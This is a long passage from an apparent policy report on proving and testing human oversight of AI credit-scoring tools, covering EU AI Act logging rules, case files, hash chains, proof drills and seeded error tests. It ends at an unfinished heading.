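Jurisdictions increasingly use the same vocabulary, partly because lawmakers copy each other. VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Vietnam's safeguards for high-risk systems drew on models from the EU and South Korea. *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, an update from the law firm Rajah & Tann, describes many of the Vietnamese law's concepts as "lifted" from the EU's act.

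The same term can mean different things in different jurisdictions. In the EU expert group's guidelines, "human-in-the-loop" means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle. The Korean guideline, which cites an international standard and a World Economic Forum document, uses the term for systems that make no decisions and only assist a person. English summaries of the Korean act use "deployer" for a business that provides AI services to others, while in the EU the term includes an employer that uses a tool on its own applicants.

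The duties have converged less. The EU, South Korea and Vietnam all require that people can intervene in high-risk or high-impact systems. The UK and California instead test whether a person had enough influence over a decision. Colorado has moved away from the European model. According to the compliance vendor GLACIS (2026), the state's new law drops mandatory risk management programmes, annual impact assessments and a safe harbour for organisations that followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The safe harbour gave these texts legal weight, which might have helped make them a common standard.

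Jurisdictions agree very little on how oversight should be proven. Fixed retention periods for deployers range from six months to five years or more, and they cover different kinds of records. The documents South Korea requires businesses to keep for five years show mainly which measures a business took, such as its criteria for intervention and its training. The logs the EU requires for six months can show what happened in a particular case. An inspector who wanted to know whether a loan officer opened a file last month would probably learn more from the EU's logs, despite the shorter period. The Korean notice also requires regular checks of the AI's performance, but no equivalent checks of the people supervising it.

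### Would harmonising the rules help?

The obvious argument for harmonising oversight rules is that it would lower compliance costs. A provider that sells one credit tool in eight markets may have to write eight descriptions of the same override button, and small providers can least afford this.

Evidence of human oversight is arguably more useful when regulators can compare it across jurisdictions. If lenders everywhere recorded overrides and tested their officers in the same way, a regulator in Singapore could see whether one bank's officers accepted far more wrong scores than officers at similar banks in London. At present, each regulator would have to work out what is normal from its own small set of cases.

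The main argument against harmonisation is that the same definition has different consequences in different places. If governments agreed that a short look at a summary counts as meaningful human involvement, UK loan applicants refused after such a look would lose their specific right to contest the decision, and Californians would lose notice and the chance to opt out. In the EU, the lender would still have all its duties under the AI Act, so applicants there would lose fairly little protection, while those elsewhere could lose most of theirs.

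Negotiators of a common standard tend to settle on what everyone can accept, which is often a duty to have a documented process, as in the NIST framework. Supporters of harmonisation can answer that the standard could be a minimum, with each country free to require more. That protects stricter laws, but every local addition reduces the savings that made harmonisation attractive.

Countries would be safer agreeing first on the evidence of oversight, then on the legal duties. They could adopt a common format for recording when an officer opened a file, what the score was and what the officer decided without committing to a view on who may appeal. Common tests of reviewers would be harder because countries would have to agree on what counts as an error. Lenders can at least check whether the borrowers they approved repaid, but not whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

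## Records that allow a decision to be reconstructed

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic records, but these concern the software much more than the person who oversees it. *Article 12*, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Act, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events throughout its lifetime. These event logs are time-ordered records that the system makes automatically while it runs. They must help to identify risks and unplanned major changes to the system, and help the provider and the deployer to monitor it once it is in use.

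Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. A credit-scoring tool's log could therefore record that the tool gave an application 43 points at 09:30, and nothing about the loan officer who refused it an hour later. Article 12 does not mention what a reviewer saw or why they agreed with the system.

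### Whether Article 12 implies more than it lists

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs cannot satisfy Article 12 where people and AI share the work. It says that many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible or from oversight that nobody exercised, and that a list of inputs, outputs and model versions will not reveal these failures. It proposes logging oversight checkpoints, transfers of authority and who was responsible for the final decision.

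This is a strained reading of the law. Legislators explicitly required logs to identify the reviewer for biometric systems, but not for any others. There is a textual argument for the reading, because logs must help deployers monitor a system in operation, and a lender can hardly monitor a credit tool without knowing when its officers reject the score. But that argument supports logging overrides more than logging reasons.

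*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) relies on Article 14 instead, which seems the better route. A log can satisfy the letter of the recording duty and still be useless as evidence of oversight. The paper argues that a good record does not fulfil the duty to make oversight possible, but that without a record people can interpret, nobody can prove that oversight was possible for a particular decision. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) also treats logging and oversight as separate duties. It cites a security standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, under which audit logs of security-critical actions should include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. The list does not include what the approver was looking at.

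*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company whose engineers started from Article 12 and installed Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracing what language models do. The team can now follow each model call, which helps it fix bugs and comply with the logging rules. But the logs identify the customer organisation, not the individual user, so they cannot show who checked a result. The paper counts this as a gap for systems that must log who verified their results. For a credit tool, this probably does not breach Article 12, but a lender that bought the product could not use its logs to prove that a loan officer had been involved.

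### How long the logs last

Article 19, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, requires providers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change this requirement. Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers.

Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. If a credit tool runs on the provider's servers, the lender may control very few of the logs and would need a contract that gives it access to the rest. Financial institutions that have to document their internal governance under EU financial services law keep the logs as part of that documentation. A bank therefore has to check banking rules as well as the AI Act before it deletes any logs.

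### What the logging standards add

Two draft standards fill in the technical detail. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* is European and concerns the AI Act, while ISO/IEC 24970 is international and covers logging by AI systems generally. As Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture*, the international standard supplies the technical specification, and the European one fits it to the Act and can create the presumption of conformity. Neither was finished in June 2026, when the international standard had just reached its final draft. The catalogue entry for the European standard gives May 2027 as its publication date, about six months before providers of stand-alone systems need it.

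In the European draft, traceability under Article 12 means that the logs should allow an authority or the provider to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could pass this test without recording anything about the loan officer. The draft's table of contents has only one heading about the people who review results, and it is in the part on biometric systems.

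The draft goes further on log retention than the Act's six months. If a foreseeable harm is irreversible, the provider must plan to keep logs until somebody can identify and attribute the harm. The draft's definition of harm includes economic interference with fundamental rights, so discriminatory lending could qualify.

CEN's version of the international draft, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, went out for comment in November 2025. It treats human oversight as one of the triggers for a log entry and gives a "user override event" as an example. Overrides are easy to log because the officer acts on the system. If refusals go out automatically unless an officer steps in, however, the officer's agreement may leave no record.

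The European draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, so a provider could log that nobody opened the bank statements before a refusal went out. Whether it must do so depends on which events it judges relevant, and under both drafts that judgement depends heavily on the provider's own risk assessment.

### A case file for one refused loan

Neither the Act nor the drafts require a complete account of a reviewed decision, so an organisation that wants one has to assemble it. A case file gathers all the records about one decision so that someone can reconstruct it later. In the invented example below, a self-employed courier in the EU applies for a loan of 24,000 euros to buy a van. On 6 March 2028 a loan officer refuses the application, as the lender's credit tool recommended.

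| Field | Entry | Question it answers | What the lender loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | Twelve monthly income figures, with zero for September; a van lease at 310 euros a month | What did the tool know about the applicant? | The ability to tell a wrong input from a wrong score |
| Model and policy version | Model 4.2; lending policy 17, which recommends refusal below 50 points | Which software and rules applied that day? | A fair check, because a later one may use rules that did not exist yet |
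| Output and explanation on screen | 43 points; "refuse"; "irregular income" | What did the officer see? | Any means of judging whether the screen misled the officer |
| Reviewer's identity and authority | Officer 112, who may approve up to 30,000 euros despite a low score | Could this person have said yes? | The difference between a decision and a formality |
| Times of opening and deciding | 10:14:05 and 10:21:40 | Was there time to read the file? | The clearest sign of a refusal after two seconds |
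| Other material | Bank statements, open from 10:15:20 | Did the officer look beyond the score? | Evidence that the officer had an independent basis for agreeing |
| Action | Refusal | What did the officer decide? | The line between the tool's recommendation and the person's decision |
| Reason | "Client paid September's invoice in October, so income is steady. Lease leaves too little for repayments." | Why did the officer agree? | The officer's reasoning, which no other field contains |
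| Later appeal | On 13 November the applicant shows that the lease ended in February; the lender approves the loan | Was the decision right, and did the lender correct it? | The chance to find out what went wrong |

The recorded reason shows that the officer rejected the tool's explanation, because the income only looked irregular, and refused the loan on a different ground. Without it, the file would show only that the officer spent seven and a half minutes on the case and agreed with the tool.

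The file also helps to locate the mistake. Both the tool and the officer relied on an out-of-date lease figure. The last payment left the courier's account on 1 February, so the officer could not tell from the statements that the lease had ended. The lender can conclude that it should ask applicants when their leases end, and that retraining this officer would achieve little.

The appeal came eight months after the refusal. A lender that kept its logs only for the six-month minimum would have deleted them on 6 September, and would have to answer the appeal, or a request for an explanation under Article 86, from whatever other records remained.

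#### Why the lender cannot simply run the tool again

Saving only the input and version number may be enough to regenerate a conventional scoring formula's output later, but a language model may give a different output when re-run. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions from the UK Parliament into 21 policy topics five times, with the same prompt and settings. Any two runs differed on 2.78 per cent of labels on average, and 5.42 per cent of the questions changed label at least once. At that rate, a lender that re-ran 1,000 old cases several times could expect around 50 to come out differently at least once, though a credit tool may be more or less stable than GPT-4o was in this test.

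The experiment identified the model by a general name, which the supplier can redirect to a newer version, rather than by a dated release. A case file that identifies the model only as "GPT-4o" has the same weakness. Yorke also lost the raw outputs of an earlier experiment when someone deleted the cloud environment that held them. The extracted labels and scores survived for only 8 of its 17 configurations. This loss shows the risk of keeping evidence in a place that nobody has marked as holding evidence.

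Records also need to cover settings outside the model. Yorke tested eight configurations of the same model with one rule, which sent an output to human review if its confidence score fell below 0.99. The share of outputs flagged for review ranged from 0.9 to 41 per cent. If a lender reviews only flagged cases, the file has to contain the version of the rule and the configuration that produced the score, or nobody can establish why one applicant's case was reviewed and another's was not.

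#### Who the reviewer was, and what the reviewer could do

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language models and found that the literature tends to invoke human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, and with what power to overrule the system.

An officer's authority can also change after a decision. If the lender cuts officer 112's limit to 20,000 euros in June, a search of the staff database in November will make it look as if the officer lacked the authority to approve this loan. The file should therefore record the limit that applied on 6 March.

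#### Joining the records

The nine fields are usually spread across several systems. The provider may hold the model version, while the document store records who opened the statements and personnel records show the officer's limits. These records need a common case number, and the systems' clocks have to be synchronized. If the document store's clock runs seven minutes fast, it will record that the officer opened the statements at 10:22:20, forty seconds after refusing the loan. An honest review would then look like an attempt to cover up a careless one. The international draft requires the system's documentation to justify the accuracy of its timestamps.

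*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a fixed specification for decision records, with six properties that a record needs before anyone can reconstruct the decision. With a shared specification, lenders would not each have to design their own. The AI Act does not impose one because it prescribes outcomes such as traceability, not technical designs (*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, 2026). This leaves room for different kinds of systems, but inspectors have to learn a new form of record at each company.

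### How to detect a change made afterwards

A case file is weak evidence if the lender can quietly edit it after a complaint. Cryptographic hashing can expose such edits. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same record always gives the same hash, a tiny change gives a very different one, and with a good function nobody can in practice find another record with the same hash.

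To protect a whole log, the system includes the previous hash each time it calculates a new one:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || r(i))

Here r(i) is record number i, h(i) is its hash, H is the hash function, and || means joining two pieces of text end to end. Every hash therefore depends on all the records before it. At regular intervals the lender sends the latest hash to an outside party, such as its auditor. The auditor doesn't need to see any records and can't learn anything useful about a long file from its hash.

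A toy version with two-digit numbers shows the effect. Each record is the number of seconds an officer spent on a case. A record's hash is the remainder after writing the previous hash in front of the record and dividing by 97. The starting value is 10 and the first record is 52, so the first hash is the remainder of 1052 ÷ 97, which is 82. Suppose someone later changes the second record from 4 seconds to 64.

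| Record | Original seconds | Original hash | Seconds after the edit | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 82 | 52 | 82 |
| 2 | 04 | 56 | 64 | 19 |
| 3 | 61 | 35 | 61 | 21 |
| 4 | 38 | 46 | 38 | 04 |

If the culprit edits the record but leaves the old hashes in place, anyone who recalculates them will find that record 2 no longer produces 56. A more careful culprit also recalculates every hash from that record onward, so the log looks consistent again, but its final hash is now 04, which doesn't match the auditor's copy, 46.

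Tampering is easy to hide with the toy function. Changing the fourth record to 80 seconds as well would bring the final hash back to 46. Real functions typically produce 256-bit hashes, so finding a replacement record that restores the final hash would take more attempts than any computer could make.

The auditor can tell from its copy that something changed, but not which record. If the lender sends a hash every evening, the auditor can narrow the edit down to a day. Sending hashes more often also leaves less time for undetected edits. An officer who refuses a loan at 10:21 and edits the entry at 11:00 will escape detection if the lender doesn't send a hash until midnight.

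The method also cannot prove that an entry was true when the system made it. An officer may have had a file open for seven minutes without reading it for that long, and if a colleague used officer 112's password, the chain will preserve the wrong name. Nor can the method detect that an entry was never made, because the hashes cover only what reached the log.

*Traccia* (2026), a proposal for a governance platform, claims more than this. The platform would hash inputs and outputs, and store the reviewer's identity, decision and comments. The paper describes the stored evidence as a guaranteed faithful representation of the original interaction, and says that linking an automated decision to the person who approved it puts Article 14 into operation. The hashes can show that the stored copy has not changed since the system hashed it, but not that the officer's screen displayed it. A link to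 an approver does not demonstrate oversight either, because the ICO's hiring manager would also have produced one with each click.

*AI Governance Verified* (Hillier, 2026) is a proposal from the company Certisyn to attach cryptographic proof to an organisation's AI governance as a whole. An independent partner would check evidence in eight areas, such as access control and logging, issue an attestation, and publish a hash of it on a public ledger that no single company can erase. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that expires in February 2027, and its cover note says it should be cited only as work in progress.

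The plan sensibly bars partners from attesting to systems they built or installed, and it requires twelve months of evidence for the highest grade. However, the document does not cover the scoring method, so a reader can verify that an attestation is unaltered but cannot check how the partner reached it. The draft also maps human oversight under Article 14 to access control, incident response and the containment of tests, so a lender could do well in all three even if its officers approved every recommendation without reading it.

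### Proof drills

An organization can have the right records and still be unable to find them. Kostakis Bouzoukas, a technology manager writing in a personal capacity, proposed a test for this in *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). In a proof drill, staff from several departments have a fixed time to assemble the file on one recent case in which AI influenced the outcome. An independent reviewer must then be able to follow the file from beginning to end.

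Bouzoukas gives the example of a firm that uses AI to prioritise customer complaints, some of them about safety. An investigator asks why one complaint received low priority. The firm can produce an ethics statement and a governance chart, but no dated record that connects the complaint, the tool's output, any human review and the final priority.

A complete file would have four parts:

- a dated trail of the input, the output, the action and any human edits
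- a record of the system in force at the time, including its version, instructions and key settings
- the main inputs that shaped the outcome, with their origins
- the person responsible for review, the checks that took place, and the reasons for any major changes afterwards

Bouzoukas suggests a limit of 72 hours as a starting point for some workflows, adjusted for risk. A failed drill points to a weak control but does not prove wrongdoing. The organisation should assign someone to fix the control and then test it again. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where organisations rehearse incidents to find problems that written plans don't show.

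For the courier's loan, the drill would quickly show whether the provider can still say what model 4.2 was, and whether anyone can establish an officer's lending limit on a past date. It also needs few resources, and a regulator could run it without auditing the whole system. The proposal does not include a trial, so it is unknown how often organisations would pass.

The regulator should pick the case, or the lender should draw it at random, because a lender that chooses its own will choose a well-documented one. A single case is also weak evidence. If 30 per cent of a lender's files are incomplete, it still has a 70 per cent chance of passing a drill on one random case, but only about a 3 per cent chance of passing on ten (0.7¹⁰). Bouzoukas specifies a recent case, but complaints often concern old ones, and a drill on last week's loan doesn't test whether the lender keeps its records long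 enough. It would make sense to include a case near the end of the retention period.

The four parts do not explicitly include the reviewer's reason for agreeing with the system, so a lender could pass the drill even if its officer refused the courier after two seconds.

### What the records cost

Storage is probably the smallest expense. A lender that decides 100,000 applications a year and keeps a 2-megabyte file on each needs 200 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap laptop. Connecting the systems costs more, and the international draft warns that logging adds complexity and can slow a system down. Officers' time may cost the most. If writing a reason takes two minutes, 100,000 reasons take about 3,300 hours, the working year of roughly two people. Two minutes is a modest addition to a seven-minute review, but it is four times as long as the thirty seconds a lender might have hoped to spend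 on the whole case.

The draft also acknowledges that developers often don't learn what they should have logged until a system is running. This encourages them to log everything, which conflicts with data minimisation, the rule that organisations should collect no more personal data than they need. A case file can hold a reference to the courier's bank statements instead of a second copy, with a hash to show that they are unaltered. The reference becomes useless if another department deletes the statements first, so the reference and the statements need the same deletion date.

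Deleting a record also breaks a hash chain, because the hashes after it can no longer be recalculated. A lender can avoid this by chaining only the hash of each record and storing the content elsewhere, so that it can erase the content and leave the chain intact. It should add random text to each record before hashing, because otherwise anyone could identify a short entry such as "refuse" by hashing the few likely alternatives.

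The records also put the reviewers under surveillance. A log that shows whether officer 112 read the bank statements can also show how long the officer's breaks were. *Engaged AI Governance* notes that identifying individual users might conflict with privacy, and VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a German engineering association's summary of the international draft, lists user IDs among the contents of logs only "where privacy permits". A lender can replace names with codes and let only investigators look them up, though in an office with three loan officers the codes will do little to hide who they are. Keeping the logs separate from performance reviews would help more. If officers believe that managers will judge them by how long a file stays open, they will leave files open, and the times will no longer indicate how long they spent reviewing.

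Reasons can lose their value in the same way. An officer who has to fill in a box 40 times a day may settle on "reviewed all information and agree with recommendation". In the forum thread on *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, Mototsugu Shiraki, who was promoting his own record format, objected that "A Rationale that records only the conclusion is not a Rationale." Shiraki also wanted reviewers to record what they were trying to protect, since they could otherwise adjust their reasons to fit the outcome. This is a good point about high-stakes medical decisions, but for a van loan, officers would probably fill in a second box with another stock phrase.

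It may work better to ask officers for one fact from the file that is missing from the tool's explanation, as the courier's officer gave with the October payment. Anyone can check that fact against the bank statements, and an officer would have to open them to find it, unless a language model read the statements and drafted a specific, accurate reason for every refusal. The international draft already has a field for which component or user generated a log entry, and a lender that lets software draft reasons should use it to record which words came from the officer.

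## Testing whether human review improves decisions

A lender with complete case files can show that its loan officers read the applications and gave reasons. To find out whether the officers improve the decisions, it has to compare the results with what would have happened otherwise. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl et al., 2026) suggests two possible standards: that the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or that they do at least no worse than the person alone. A lender needs the first comparison if it would otherwise let its credit tool decide, and the second if it would otherwise employ officers without a tool.

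Both comparisons require someone to know the right answers, which can be expensive or impossible to establish. Organisations therefore also use indicators that are easier to collect, but each can mislead.

### What an override rate hides

In its consultation draft, the Dutch Data Protection Authority says that tracking how often reviewers reject an algorithm's outcome is a simple method that can serve as a starting point for further investigation. According to Digital Policy Alert, the final guidance still asks for monitoring through metrics that include override rates.

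Suppose a credit tool makes 1,000 recommendations to approve or refuse a loan, and 40 of them are wrong. The officers override 36.

| | Officer overrides | Officer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool is wrong | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Tool is right | 24 | 936 | 960 |
| Total | 36 | 964 | 1,000 |

The officers corrected 12 of the tool's mistakes, missed 28 and introduced 24 new ones by overruling recommendations that were right. The lender ends up with 52 wrong decisions, 12 more than if it had followed the tool every time. A manager might still think that the officers catch most of the mistakes, because their override rate of 3.6 per cent is close to the tool's 4 per cent error rate. With a different choice of files, the same 36 overrides could have left as few as 4 wrong decisions or as many as 76.

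The lender can discover this by rechecking only the 36 files in which the officer overrode the tool, not all 1,000. An accepted recommendation has the same result with or without an officer, so only overrides can make the decisions better or worse than the tool's. If experts decide the 36 files afresh, without knowing which answer came from the officer, and agree with the officer in 12 and the tool in 24, review has added a net 12 errors. When all errors count equally, overrides help only if more than half of them are right.

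Finding the 28 missed errors takes much more work, because they are scattered among 964 accepted files. A random sample of 100 accepted files would contain about three of them.

### Skill and reluctance

The officers might add errors because they cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones, or because they intervene too readily. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates these explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

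The calculation starts from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong recommendations that the officers override, here 12 out of 40, or 0.30. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct recommendations that they override, here 24 out of 960, or 0.025.

The theory assumes that each file gives the officer an impression of how wrong the recommendation is. Wrong recommendations look worse on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. The officer overrides a recommendation whenever the impression passes a threshold. If the impressions in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, we can calculate how far apart the curves are and where the threshold lies from the override rate in each group.

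The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. A rate of 0.5 gives zero, and lower rates give negative numbers. For example, z(0.30) is −0.52 and z(0.025) is −1.96.

d' = z(H) − z(F) = −0.52 + 1.96 = 1.44

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2 = (0.52 + 1.96) / 2 = 1.24

Sensitivity, written d', measures how well the officers distinguish correct AI outputs from incorrect ones. Officers who overrode files at random would score zero. The criterion, c, measures their reluctance to override. A value of zero means that they favor neither overriding nor accepting, and a positive value means that they want fairly strong evidence before they override.

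These officers therefore have some skill at spotting wrong recommendations and are already reluctant to override. But correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 24 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many new errors. The next table shows what would happen if they kept the same skill but changed their threshold for overriding.

| Criterion c | Errors corrected | Correct recommendations overturned | Wrong decisions left |
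|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 20 | 73 | 93 |
| 1.24 (actual) | 12 | 24 | 52 |
| 2.21 | 3 | 2 | 39 |
| Never override | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Telling these officers to be more critical would make the results worse. Even the best threshold, 2.21, removes only one error in 40. A substantial improvement would need a higher d', which the lender might achieve by giving officers relevant facts that the tool lacks.

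*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of people who take advice from an AI. Accepting more advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can worsen them when the person is more accurate. In that paper, a positive c means a tendency to reject advice, the opposite of the convention here, so anyone comparing published figures has to check the sign.

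Counting errors also treats them all as equally harmful. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson et al., 2026) gives the standard formula for the best override threshold, which depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If both kinds do equal harm, an officer should override only when the evidence is at least 24 times as likely to appear with a wrong recommendation as with a right one. If missing an error does four times the harm of overturning a correct recommendation, the figure falls to 6, almost exactly the officers' current threshold. With each missed error counted as four units of harm and each overturned correct recommendation as one, their review cuts the total from 160 units to 136.

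That weighting is hard to justify in lending, where a wrongly refused applicant suffers equally whether the tool or the officer made the mistake. It is easier to defend in medical screening, when people review scans to catch tumours the tool missed, because an unnecessary override may lead only to another scan.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that people using two AI systems can perform equally well while making different kinds of mistakes. Accuracy alone can conceal this difference, so a lender should report the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

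### How much time review takes

An officer who decides 400 cases in a 7.5-hour day has 67 seconds for each, with no breaks. If 100 of the cases need three minutes each, only 30 seconds remain for each of the others. A reasonable-looking average can therefore hide hundreds of very short reviews, so the lender should look at the full distribution of review times.

Review times, like other records, are better evidence that a review was not careful than that it was. If reading an application and the bank statements takes four minutes, an officer can finish at most 112 files a day, so a report of 400 carefully reviewed files in one day cannot be true. The Dutch Data Protection Authority says that no single amount of time is ideal, because it depends on the decision. It suggests estimating the time reviewers need by running through the process with them several times, using synthetic data if necessary.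 The EDPS checklist says that operators should not do other work during oversight tasks. Such work would make review times hard to interpret.

Setting a target for speed would be a mistake. Peh and colleagues record how long candidates take in their test of working with AI but leave the time out of the score, because the fastest candidate will always be one who submits the AI's answer without reading it.

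### Deciding before seeing the tool's answer

Like the EDPS, the Dutch Data Protection Authority recommends regularly giving reviewers a case to decide without the algorithm. It also suggests adding randomly chosen people to the queue of those the algorithm selected for further review, so that reviewers can't assume every file is there for a good reason.

Reviewers' unaided decisions give the baseline for the second standard, doing no worse than the person alone. An organisation learns more if reviewers commit to an answer before seeing the tool's and may revise it afterwards, because it can count how often the tool led them from a wrong answer to a right one and how often the reverse happened.

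Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer might also improve decisions by preventing anchoring, in which what people see first tends to shape their later judgement. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* reports that the Dutch draft warns about this effect. Schlicker and colleagues tested the idea with 30 practising physicians and 18 final-year medical students, who classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before judging, while the other half gave their own answer first and could then revise it.

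The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, then made it progressively less accurate. It was right 90 per cent of the time in the first block of ten recordings, 60 per cent in the second, 50 per cent in the third and 0 per cent in the last.

Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked. In the first block, they got 81 per cent right, so they would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave. In the last block, they got 58 per cent right. Those who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's got 52 per cent right in that block, against 65 per cent for the others. Their initial answers were not significantly less accurate than before, but they abandoned some correct ones after seeing the AI's. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly.

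The study is small, and real systems rarely fail this quickly or completely. The last block also paired sounds with the wrong images, so the researchers cannot separate the effects of that mismatch from those of the AI's errors. Still, the result weakens the case for early answers as a remedy. They were useful as a measurement because they let the researchers see that the AI had made participants less accurate than they were alone.

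*Beyond AI advice* examines an arrangement in which a person and the AI decide separately, so the reviewer cannot defer to the AI, and a second person breaks the tie when they disagree. If each person is right 80 per cent of the time, the AI 90 per cent, and their mistakes are independent, the final decision is right in 92.8 per cent of cases. The second person has to review 26 per cent of all cases. With a tool like the lender's, the same people would lower accuracy from 96 to 94.7 per cent, so independence cannot make up for a large gap in skill.

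### Planting errors

In a seeded test, an organisation repeatedly places misleading data or outputs among real cases to see whether reviewers disagree with them. The Dutch Data Protection Authority compares this to mystery shopping, in which a company sends pretend customers to check its service. Because the organisation knows the right answers, it can measure the share of these errors that reviewers catch without searching hundreds of accepted files for mistakes.

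Seeded tests can also help reviewers stay alert. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that people rely on a system more with each satisfactory use, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct this reliance. A planted error gives reviewers practice with a failure they might otherwise not meet for months, provided someone tells them the result.

#### How many errors to plant

A perfect score on a short test is weak evidence that an officer rarely misses errors. An officer who misses 5 per cent of errors has about a 4.6 per cent chance (0.95⁶⁰) of catching 60 in a row. Catching all 60 therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 5 per cent. In general, if an officer catches all n errors in a test, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3/n, so showing a rate below 1 per cent takes about 300 errors. This approximation is less accurate for small tests.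 With ten errors it gives 30 per cent, while the exact limit is 26 per cent.

Results with some misses are uncertain too. If the 12 hits out of 40 in the lender's example came from a seeded test, the officers' true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 45 per cent.

If one file in 100 contains a planted error, an officer who reviews 100 files a day needs 60 working days to see 60 planted errors. Planting more would shorten the test, but officers who find errors often may become more careful than usual. The lender could pool the results of ten officers and finish in six days, but the team's average could mask one careless officer's poor results.

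The formula for d' also fails for a perfect score, because z(1) is infinite. Peh and colleagues use a common correction that adds half a hit and one case, so 10 hits out of 10 become 10.5 out of 11, or 0.95.

#### Which errors to plant

An officer who overrides every file would catch every planted error. Peh and colleagues therefore also include true but surprising statements and score whether people leave correct content alone. For the lender, that means including unusual applications that the tool gets right, such as one from a courier with irregular invoices but a steady income.

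The direction of the errors also matters. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers received a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. They also received a list showing which of the five answers were correct, so they could work out that the fair mark was 8 in some cases and 2 in others. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed mark to an AI or to a colleague.

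When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks ended up on average 1.4 points from the fair one if they thought a colleague had proposed it, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. A regression puts the difference at 0.3 points, or 22 per cent. When the proposed mark was too generous, it made no statistically significant difference whether teachers thought it came from a colleague or an AI. Each teacher marked one exercise in a survey, with no student waiting for the grade, so the effect may be larger or smaller in daily work. But a lender that tests its reviewers by planting only wrongful approvals could miss a tendency to accept wrongful refusals, and the automation-bias test in the draft European standard would have the same weakness if it allowed errors in one direction only.

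A newer problem is that reviewers may use AI assistants to pass these tests. In simulations by Peh and colleagues, a current language model with access to the source material corrected every planted error in a draft in all 15 runs. A loan officer could likewise paste the file into a chatbot and pass the seeded test without using any judgement. The applicant might still get a better decision, but the test would have measured the chatbot's performance instead of the officer's. Peh and colleagues, who work for an institute developing a commercial test of AI skills, switch the AI off after candidates submit their work and then question them about the work. A lender could do the same with a few files a month.

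#### Keeping the test away from real applicants

The EDPS allows planted anomalies only where they do not harm individuals or the operators' performance. This rules out changing a real applicant's score to test whether the officer notices. It is safer to invent applicants, or to reuse closed cases with the personal details replaced, and to block any letter or payment that the officer's decision would trigger. The lender also has to keep these test cases out of its statistics and the data it uses to retrain the tool.

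An officer may discover that an applicant is invented, for example by phoning to ask about a missing invoice. The lender can have a colleague answer as the applicant, which costs more but also tests whether officers look for information outside the file. Real applicants may wait slightly longer because officers spend time on invented ones. The delay is small if one file in 100 is invented, but it would be harder to accept in an emergency department.

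### Agreement between reviewers

When two people review the same file independently, their disagreements can reveal unclear policies, differences in training or hard cases. The EDPS checklist calls for a record of how often operators disagree and a formal way to settle their disputes.

Two reviewers who accept nearly everything will agree on most files, even if they choose their overrides at random. If two officers each override 36 of the same 1,000 files at random, they will agree on about 93 per cent of them. The number of overrides they share is more informative. Chance alone would produce one or two, so 20 shared overrides would show that both officers are responding to something in the files.

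Two officers may agree for the wrong reasons. They can share a mistaken belief about couriers' incomes, or both defer to what the screen shows, as two people checking the same biometric match can. Hiding the score and the first officer's answer from the second officer helps prevent deference but does not correct shared beliefs. Disagreement is not always an error, because a lender's policy may allow different reasonable conclusions about an irregular income.

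### Successful appeals

An appeal can expose a mistake that nobody inside the organisation noticed, such as the courier's expired van lease. The Dutch Data Protection Authority wants organisations to count and follow up complaints, objections and requests for human intervention. Several successful appeals on the same ground are good evidence of a fault in the process.

The number of appeals is a poor measure of the number of errors. Suppose that half of the lender's 52 wrong decisions are refusals and that one in ten of those applicants appeals. Appeals will then reveal only two or three of the 52 errors. Applicants who wrongly received a loan have no reason to complain, and those wrongly refused may not know that they can. If appeals fall by half, the officers may have improved, or the lender may have made the appeal form harder to find.

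The success rate of appeals depends on who decides them. An officer who sees the tool's score and a colleague's refusal may defer to both, so a low success rate could mean that the original decisions were sound or that the appeals process repeats their mistakes. Having a new reviewer decide some appeals without seeing the score or the refusal would help to show which is true.

### When measuring changes the work

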